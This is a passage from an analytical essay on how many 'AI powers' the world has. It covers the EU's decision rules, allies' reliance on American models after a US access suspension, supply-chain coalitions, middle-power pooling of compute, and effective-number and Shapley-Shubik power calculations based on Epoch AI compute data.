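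The Union has since grown from 15 members to 27. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 brought back the outside pressure that Waltz thought was missing, and the members responded with sanctions and weapons. But the unanimity rule remained, and Hungary alone held up billions of euros meant to repay other members for arms they had sent to Ukraine.

Trade works differently, because the European Union can overrule even its largest member. In October 2024 its members voted on extra duties on Chinese electric cars, with ten in favour, five against and twelve abstaining. Germany, the largest member, voted no because its car makers feared Chinese retaliation. Under the Union's rules the European Commission, its executive, could impose the duties unless at least 15 members with 65 percent of the population objected. The Commission imposed them, and German customs officers have had to collect them ever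 since.

| Matter | Who decides | Can the Union overrule a member? |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs | The Commission, unless a large majority of members objects | Yes |
| Rules for general-purpose AI models | The Commission enforces one law for all members | Yes |
| Export licences for chipmaking machines | Each national government, using a partly common list | Mostly no |
| Defence | All members together, by unanimity | No |
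| Computing power | Companies and national governments, with some joint purchases | No |

European computing power is also small. By Segal's figures for May 2025, all countries other than the United States and China together had only about 10 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance. JUPITER, a German supercomputer that the Union helped to pay for, opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips. In February 2025 the Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Anthropic's October 2025 agreement with Google was for up to a million chips, though Google's and Nvidia's chips are not directly comparable. The French lab Mistral gained a European backer in 2025 when ASML paid €1.3 billion for about 11 percent of it, but that partnership is between two companies and doesn't pool resources on behalf of the Union.

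The Union's reach over AI comes mostly from its laws. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, gives the Commission sole power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover and require it to withdraw a model from the European market. This closely resembles what Washington did to Anthropic in June, but Anthropic could respond to the Commission by leaving Europe and losing about 450 million potential customers, while leaving the United States would mean abandoning most of its staff and data centres. The AI Act doesn't apply to military uses, and under the Union's treaty "national security remains the sole responsibility of each Member State".

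The European Union acts as one unit on tariffs and AI regulation, but as 27 separate states on most of what makes an AI power in a war. To become a single AI power, it would need majority votes on defence and export licences, and either a leading model or enough computing power to build one. Waltz thought the world would start to treat Europe as a major force if France and Britain merged their nuclear forces into the core of a European military organisation. Britain left the Union in 2020, and although the two governments agreed in July 2025 that they could coordinate their nuclear forces, each kept control of its own. The AI equivalent of such a merger might be a shared lab that every member's armed forces relied on and whose models no single government could withhold.

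### Do allies share in American AI power?

The other candidate is the United States together with its allies. An ally shares in American AI power if it has a say in how Washington uses that power, or keeps something useful when Washington refuses it access. Otherwise it is a customer, which may still benefit enormously, as Britain did from American arms in 1941, but those benefits depend on Washington's decisions.

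The June suspension is a good test of whether Washington treats its allies as a bloc. The US government could have let NATO members keep the models, but the order covered every foreign national, so it treated a British hospital, a French ministry and a Chinese military laboratory alike. By contrast, a chip export rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 would have exempted 18 close partners from most limits, though the Trump administration dropped it that May.

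Europeans quickly started to talk about a "kill switch". They had long assumed that access to frontier AI was commercially stable and politically neutral, according to Fried in *Who Governs the Machine?*, a report for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. France's advisory council on AI and digital affairs called the suspension "the materialization of the kill switch" and described digital technologies as "fundamentally an instrument of power". Fried thinks Washington underestimated how strongly its allies would react.

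Washington argued that the most capable models are like advanced chips or weapons technology, whose spread a responsible government has to control. Fried takes this argument seriously and warns against exaggerating the resemblance to Chinese state control. An American official could fairly add that allies lost access to two models for 18 days because of a security concern, and that most allies had relied on American technology without trouble for decades.

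But the allies complained that they had no part in how Washington used its power, and that answer addresses only whether Washington used it well. Fried describes Europe as shocked, which it wouldn't have been if its governments had helped make the decision. Fried argues that European organisations should now treat frontier models as critical infrastructure and ask how easily they could switch supplier if access ended at short notice.

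Two American national security researchers offer a way to put numbers on this. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, define a nation's AI sovereignty as the extent to which it independently controls its AI technologies. They compare a country that relies on foreign AI to an air force that flies from borrowed airfields, which may be excellent until the owner closes them. They propose two measures:

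- the share of the computing power a nation uses that it controls itself
- the share of the frontier models available to it that are its own

Suppose a country uses 20 units of computing power, 15 of them supplied by American companies, and four frontier models, all American. By Clancy and Naugle's notional measures, its sovereignty is 25 percent in computing power and zero in models. While it keeps its American access, it might be as capable as a country that built everything at home. Clancy and Naugle haven't calculated these measures for real countries, but the measures separate what an ally can do with American permission from what it could do without it. Counts of AI powers often mix these up.

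The American-led group could become one unit in two ways. Washington could give its allies a binding vote on decisions such as the June order. NORAD is a precedent, since one commander, answerable to both governments, has directed the air defence of the United States and Canada since the 1950s. Or Washington could become able to overrule its allies on AI as it overrules its own labs, in which case the group would act as one, but only as a larger American pole. Neither seems close, as Washington switched off Europe's access without European consent, and the European Union wrote its AI Act without American consent.

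### What supply-chain coalitions bind their members to do

The most prominent AI coalition is Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips to data centres. On 25 June, Combs (2026) reported in *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* that American officials had announced plans to expand the coalition and promoted a shared international commitment on the future of AI. At the time, the US was still denying its partners' citizens access to Fable 5.

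In November the United States, India, Israel and seven other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity (Open Magazine, *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*). The declaration aims to secure AI infrastructure, protect sensitive technologies and reduce dependence on foreign supply chains (Israel National News, *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*, 2026). The partners agreed to treat protecting AI supply chains as a shared endeavour (Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026).

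The signatories committed to much less than these aims might suggest. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that the declaration sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions. There is also a proposed fund of $250 million, and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) questions how the partners will finance, carry out and monitor these commitments. The four largest American technology companies planned to spend about $740 billion on capital projects in 2026, so the fund equals about three hours of their spending.

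The limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China have had far more effect, although they rest on a looser arrangement. In January 2023 Japan and the Netherlands agreed to join controls that Washington had introduced the previous October. They signed no public treaty, and each government wrote its own rules and issues its own licences, so either could relax its controls without asking the other. American law makes this less likely, because Washington claims authority over some foreign products that contain American parts or rely on American technology.

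Waltz argued that powerful states create international institutions, which survive in their original form only while they serve their creators' major interests. When the postwar system of fixed exchange rates stopped suiting the United States, President Nixon ended the dollar's link to gold in 1971. Pax Silica could become a single AI power only if its members could decide together who gets chips and the decision bound Washington too. The suspension of Fable 5 suggests that Washington would not accept that.

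### States that can block without leading

The Netherlands has never let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China, so Chinese chipmakers have struggled to match the best chips from Taiwan. Few great powers could have done as much damage to China's AI industry by refusing a licence. But the Dutch government refused after years of American pressure, and ASML's machines contain important American parts.

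The Dutch also learned in 2025 how little this position protects them. In September their government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen, because it feared that the owner was moving technology and production abroad. China responded by stopping exports of the chips that Nexperia finishes there. The chips are simple and cheap, but car makers on several continents soon warned of shortages. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

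Taiwan's position is stronger, because others would need years to replace its chip factories, but it is also more dangerous. Taiwan relies on American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion, and only about a dozen states formally recognise it. In September 2025 it announced limits on chip sales to South Africa, which was trying to move Taiwan's office out of the capital, but suspended the limits within days.

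Kaplan's sixth model, the "unit veto" system, does not fit the Netherlands or Taiwan. In that system, any actor, however small, can destroy any other before being destroyed itself. Boulding compared it to the Wild West, where the Colt revolver made weak men the equals of strong ones. The Netherlands and Taiwan can only slow others down, and others can retaliate in ways that hurt them more. Waltz, discussing Japan, argued that a state with most but not all of a great power's capabilities is vulnerable to states that have the rest. The Netherlands and Taiwan have far fewer of those capabilities than Japan does.

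Neither state is likely to become a pole alone, because each would need an army, energy and frontier labs on a scale it can't support. Both already count as units because they are states with some control over their own exports, though each has to worry about what Washington will tolerate. They matter most as possible members of a bloc, since one that included both would have something Washington and Beijing badly need.

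### Pooling by the middle powers

In January 2026 the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that middle powers had to act together. He said Canada was working with like-minded democracies on AI so that they wouldn't have to choose between dominant states and giant cloud companies. Others have proposed a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory near Geneva, or an "Airbus for AI", after the aircraft maker that French and German companies set up in 1970 with their governments' support.

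CERN's members share the cost of machines that none of them would build alone, and most decisions need only a simple majority of the member states. CERN publishes its results, so its members have little to fight over. Airbus, by contrast, is a commercial company that keeps its technology, and it now delivers more airliners than Boeing. It shows that European states can catch up with an American industry if they spend a lot over decades, but an AI lab that took that long might catch up only after others had made the important decisions about AI.

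Boulding thought that large organisations suffer mostly from breakdowns in communication, so better communication makes bigger ones workable. He also thought that as it became cheaper to send weapons over long distances, competition between states grew more intense and states became less viable. Frontier AI may push the middle powers together in a similar way, because few of them could afford to compete alone. They also have complementary strengths. Clancy and Naugle point out that a nation with plenty of AI chips can still stall for lack of electricity or water, and a group with Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and Gulf energy would have fewer such gaps. The group would also be easier to attack, and Clancy and Naugle mention that Iran has already targeted data centers with drones.

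An example shows why the decision procedure matters as much as the money. Suppose three countries control 4, 3 and 3 units of computing power, each rents another 10 from American companies, and training a frontier model takes 8. None of them controls enough to train one alone, but together they control 10 units and can. Their sovereignty on Clancy and Naugle's first measure barely changes, since together they control 25 percent of the computing power they use (10 of 40 units), compared with 23 to 29 percent separately. On the second measure it rises from zero, because they now have a model of their own.

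But if any of the three withdraws, the other two have 6 or 7 units and the project stops. Any country that can take its chips back therefore has a veto, even if the founding agreement provides for majority votes. The group could put the chips under common ownership on one site, although the host country could still seize them. Or it could find a fourth member with 3 units. The total would then be 13, and any single country could leave without stopping the project.

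The members would also have to agree on who leads. Waltz quotes a senior European diplomat on why Europe preferred an American leader to one of its own: "A European power broker is a hegemonic power." The same fear could make Canada, Japan or South Korea reluctant to rely on a lab in Paris, and France reluctant to rely on one in Tokyo. If they trust each other less than they trust Washington, they may keep renting from American companies even after another suspension.

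## The same AI world counted three ways

When three countries pool their chips, three small entries on a list of AI powers become one larger entry. The effective number shows how much such a change matters because it accounts for the actors' sizes. The political scientists Markku Laakso and Rein Taagepera proposed it in 1979 for parliaments, where a simple count gives ten parties even if two are large and eight are tiny.

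The effective number of actors is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of their shares, with each share written as a fraction. Three actors with a third each give 1 ÷ (1/9 + 1/9 + 1/9) = 3. If one of them has 80 percent and the others 10 percent each, the result is 1 ÷ 0.66, or about 1.5. The sum of squares is the chance that two equally powerful chips, picked at random from the world's stock, belong to the same actor. Antitrust officials use the same sum to measure how concentrated a market is.

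### One set of figures, three results

Segal's figures for GPU cluster performance in May 2025, which came from Epoch AI, give the United States about 75 percent and China 15 percent. The other 10 percent can stand for ten countries with 1 percent each. The effective number of states is then

1 ÷ (0.75² + 0.15² + 10 × 0.01²) = 1 ÷ 0.586 ≈ 1.7.

If the American share is split equally among four firms, at 18.75 percent each, and the other shares stay the same, the sum of squares falls to 0.164 and the effective number rises to about 6.1. If the ten small countries instead join the United States in a bloc with 85 percent, the sum rises to 0.745 and the effective number falls to about 1.3.

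The distribution of chips is the same in all of these calculations. The 6.1 is a little unfair because it splits the United States into firms but counts China as one actor. Splitting China's 15 percent four ways as well gives 6.8, so nearly all of the increase comes from how we treat the United States.

The choice of units also matters more than errors in the data, which could be large. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures in this dataset as lower bounds, because its coverage is limited and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure. But if China had twice the computing power the dataset records, the effective number of states would rise only from 1.7 to 2.0.

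### Newer figures by country

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an October 2026 estimate, based on customs records, that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. With the other 18 percent spread over eighteen countries, the effective number of states is about 1.9. If all eighteen are counted in the American bloc, the effective number of blocs is about 1.2.

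The estimates of 1.7 and 1.9 measure different things, so the rise doesn't mean that the world became less concentrated. The May 2025 estimate is a snapshot of large clusters, while the newer one adds up several years of chip deliveries. Recent deliveries suggest greater concentration. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, puts the American share of new computing power at 78 percent in the first half of 2026. When one actor has 78 percent, the effective number is below 1.65, however the others divide the remainder.

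China has a larger share of the world's AI chips than of its AI computing power. According to 何, it has about 18 percent of the chips, but many of them are weaker models, partly because of American export controls. Counting chips without adjusting for their performance therefore makes computing power look more evenly divided among countries than it is.

### Newer figures by company

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) measures computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. At the end of 2025 Google held the equivalent of around 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total. Microsoft had just under 3.5 million, Amazon about 2.5 million, Meta about 2.3 million and Oracle just over 1 million. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent of the total, less than Google, Microsoft, Amazon or Meta alone.

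The five American companies together held 71 percent. If China counts as one owner and the remaining 24 percent belongs to small owners with 1 percent each, the effective number of owners is about 7.8. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* doesn't fully break down that remainder, and the assumption that it belongs to small owners puts 7.8 near the top of the possible range. If a single company owned the whole remainder, the number would be about 5.5.

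OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear in this count because they rent nearly all their computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much computing power five leading labs were using in December 2025, whoever owned the chips.

| Lab | Computing power used (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent interval | Share of the five labs' total |
|---|---|---|---|
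| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

The five labs have an effective number of 4.5 among themselves, which makes them nearly equal. But rental deals can change this quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. If we move that many from SpaceXAI to Anthropic in the December figures and change nothing else, the number falls to 4.2, even though the owner of the chips stays the same.

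These estimates cover only part of the world's AI. About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, but chips take time to install, so Epoch AI estimates that perhaps 16 million were running. On that estimate, the five labs used about 38 percent of the total. Much of the rest probably went to smaller developers, recommendation systems for feeds and advertisements, and models for fields such as biology and robotics.

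### What the data covers

The May 2025 estimate has the least complete coverage. According to *US vs China*, a website that charts Epoch AI's cluster data, the dataset covers about 10 to 20 percent of the world's cluster performance. The dataset has also aged quickly, since *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers was doubling every nine months.

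*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that Epoch AI's July 2026 list of large data centres had more than 60 sites, running or under construction, equal to about 27 percent of the world's deployed AI computing power. China had three of the largest 60. But a country that spreads its chips over many medium-sized buildings would look weaker on such a list than it is.

The ownership data covers chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei, which Epoch AI thinks make up the vast majority of dedicated AI computing power. It leaves out chips smuggled into China, which Epoch AI estimates at 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the middle estimate would raise China's share of ownership from about 5 percent to about 8 percent. Adding the highest would raise it to about 13 percent, which is more than double the original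 figure but still far below the American share.

Neither the ownership data nor the smuggling estimate includes the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, which American export rules generally allow. China therefore uses more AI chips than it owns, but nobody has published how many more.

### Why a count isn't enough

An effective number of about 2 can describe two equal rivals, or one actor with 70 percent and thirty others with 1 percent each. The two rivals can hold each other in check, but the actor with 70 percent outweighs everyone else combined. The effective number doesn't measure which coalitions could dominate, and a balance of power depends on that.

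In a small game with invented weights, three American labs have 20 units of power each, China has 30, and all other countries together have 10, for a total of 100. A coalition dominates if it has more than 50 units.

In 1954, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik proposed a way to measure power in such a game. In their method, actors join a coalition one at a time until one of them takes the total past 50, giving the coalition a majority. An actor's Shapley-Shubik index is the share of all possible joining orders in which that actor takes the total past 50. Five actors can join in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders.

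Suppose the actors join in the order China, lab A, others, lab B, lab C. China brings 30 and lab A raises the total to 50, which isn't quite enough. The others raise it to 60, so they tip the coalition although they are the weakest actor. They can do this only if China and exactly one lab have already joined. That lab can be any of the three, it and China can join in either order, and so can the two remaining labs, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 orders.

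China tips the coalition if it joins after one lab and the others (12 orders), after two labs (12 orders), or after two labs and the others (18 orders), for a total of 42 of the 120 possible orders. By the same method, each of the three labs tips it in 22 orders and the others in 12. Dividing by 120 gives indices of 0.18 for each lab, 0.35 for China and 0.10 for the others.

China has more influence than its 30 percent weight suggests. China and one lab have exactly 50 percent, which isn't enough to dominate, but China can dominate with any two labs, or with one lab and the others. No actor can dominate alone, and each is useful as a partner.

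### Owen's unions

If Washington can make the three labs act together, their bloc has 60 units, a majority on its own, so it holds all the power and China and the others have none. China still has 30 units, but its index has dropped from 0.35 to zero because three American companies' relationship with their government has changed.

The game theorist Guillermo Owen worked out a general method for such cases in 1977. His value applies to games with "a priori unions", groups whose members have agreed to act together before the bargaining starts. It works like the Shapley-Shubik index, but counts only the joining orders in which members of the same union come one after another. Of the 120 orders in this game, 36 keep the three labs together. In all 36, the player whose joining makes the coalition a winning one is a lab, so each lab gets a third.

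The method is more useful when a union falls short of a majority, because it then measures both the union's power and how the members divide it. The table shows four versions of the same game.

| Who acts together | Each American lab | China | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Labs A and B | A and B 0.21, C 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| China and the others | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
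| All three labs | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

If only two labs unite, the lab that stays out gains more than either of the labs that joined. Lab C then has the same index as China, even though China is 50 percent stronger. If a government tries to unite its labs one by one, the last lab might therefore have a good reason to hold out. If China and the other countries unite, both gain, which gives some support to the idea that weaker powers combine against a stronger side.

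### What the result depends on

The game makes sense only if the players' power can be added together, and AI labs are harder to combine than armies. Anthropic runs much of its work on chips that Amazon and Google designed, while OpenAI has relied mostly on Nvidia's, and software for one kind of chip often needs rewriting for another. OpenAI also used about half its computing power in 2025 to serve around a billion people, according to Epoch AI. A government that wanted all of that computing power for a national project would have to switch off ChatGPT. Three players with 20 points of power each might therefore have much less than 60 together.

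The threshold matters too. If a coalition needed more than two-thirds of all power to dominate, the union of 60 would need a partner, and either China or the others would be enough. The union's index would be 0.67, and China and the others would have 0.17 each.

The union also needs every lab to stay in it during a crisis, because losing any one would leave it with only 40. If each lab had a 90 percent chance of obeying Washington, independently of the others, the chance that all three would obey is about 73 percent. If one refused and acted alone, the game would return to the second row of the table, and China's index would return to 0.25. So far, Washington has made labs withhold products but hasn't made rivals work together.

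The game uses a single number for each actor's power, and the usual choice is control of computing power. The performance of Chinese labs suggests that this is only a rough measure. *US vs China*, using Stanford's data, puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percentage points in early 2026, although private investment in AI was 23 times as large in the United States in 2025. The gap was wider on research-level physics problems, so the 2.7-point figure probably understates the American lead. Even so, China's share of computing power almost certainly understates how good its models are.

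Even the unit of computing power is debatable. H100-equivalents compare chips by rated speed, but as Epoch AI points out, chips also differ in memory and software. The measure is a better guide to how well chips train models than to how well they run them. Huawei's chips may perform worse in practice than their ratings suggest.

Compared with real data, the invented weights look too generous to the labs. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together used about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, 28 percent of the 16 million that were probably running. Even with Meta and SpaceXAI, they would fall short of half. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon owned about 54 percent of the world's AI computing power. If computing power is the measure, Washington could get a majority by uniting these three cloud companies, but not by uniting the labs alone.

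This could change. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's computing power and increase their share by a third each year. They would have 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. The example illustrates the arithmetic and is not a forecast, because the labs could sustain that growth only while other users had chips left to give up.

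### Location, owner or supplier

A cloud company's chips may sit in a foreign country and come from another company, so it isn't obvious which country "controls" them. *人工智能计算主权*, a study of "compute sovereignty" by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, separates three levels: the amount of AI computing power on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips.

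ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports figures for nine cloud providers with about 70 percent of the market. They had 225 cloud regions (clusters of large, connected data centres), of which 132 had AI chips. Those 132 were in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suitable for training AI. Counting by location therefore gives 33 powers, or 24 if only countries with training chips qualify. Weighting by computing power reduces the number to about 2, because most of these countries have so little.

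*Compute North vs. Compute South*, an earlier study by the same researchers, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, looked only at location. Location matters if governments want to regulate AI through the data centres on their territory, but counting by location can credit a host country with power that a foreign company could take away.

The table uses the Epoch AI figures to give the effective number of countries at each level, and adds the place where the chips are assembled.

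| What decides a chip's country | Largest shares | Effective number of countries |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chip ended up | United States 72%, China 10% | 1.9 |
| Nationality of its owner | United States at least 71%, China about 5% | 1.1 to 2.0 |
| Nationality of its designer, 2026 output | United States about 96% or more | 1.1 or less |
| Where a factory packages it | Taiwan, almost all | About 1 |

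The range for owners is wide because nobody knows the nationality of many of the smaller ones. If those owners were all American, the number would be 1.1. The figure for designers is based on Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The figure leaves out smaller Chinese designers, so the true number is probably slightly higher.

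Among companies, chip suppliers are also more concentrated than chip owners. Nvidia's chips make up most of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, and Google's own chips made up about a fifth at the end of 2025. However the rest is divided, those two shares put the effective number of suppliers below 3.5, compared with up to 7.8 for owners. Google's share is probably growing. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which makes the chips with Google, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, about half as much as Google had accumulated by the end of 2025.

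The last row gives the strangest result, a world in which Taiwan is the only AI power. Taiwan could stop the supply of new chips for a while, but it couldn't switch off the ones already in Virginia or use them itself. Control over supply affects future computing power, while the other levels affect what countries can use today. A break in supply would also hurt some countries more than others. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor shocks as the United States.

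AI data centres could soon be located in one country and owned by companies from another. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, warns that limited grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition are making it harder to build data centres in the United States, while the Gulf states offer energy and capital. According to Epoch AI's cluster data, OpenAI's planned data centre in Abu Dhabi is part of a five-gigawatt campus that the Emirati company G42 will build and run with several American companies.

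Suppose American companies moved a tenth of the world's AI chips from the United States to the Gulf. The American share by location would fall from 72 to 62 percent, the Gulf would match China's 10 percent, and the effective number of states would rise from 1.9 to about 2.5. The shares by owner would not change. Lehdonvirta, quoted in Digitpatrox's *So much for data sovereignty*, thinks countries that produce computing power could gain the kind of influence oil producers have had. A Gulf government that could give orders to an American-owned data centre, as Saudi Arabia did to Aramco in 1973, should be counted as holding the chips on its territory, though it would still need Washington's permission to buy the next generation.
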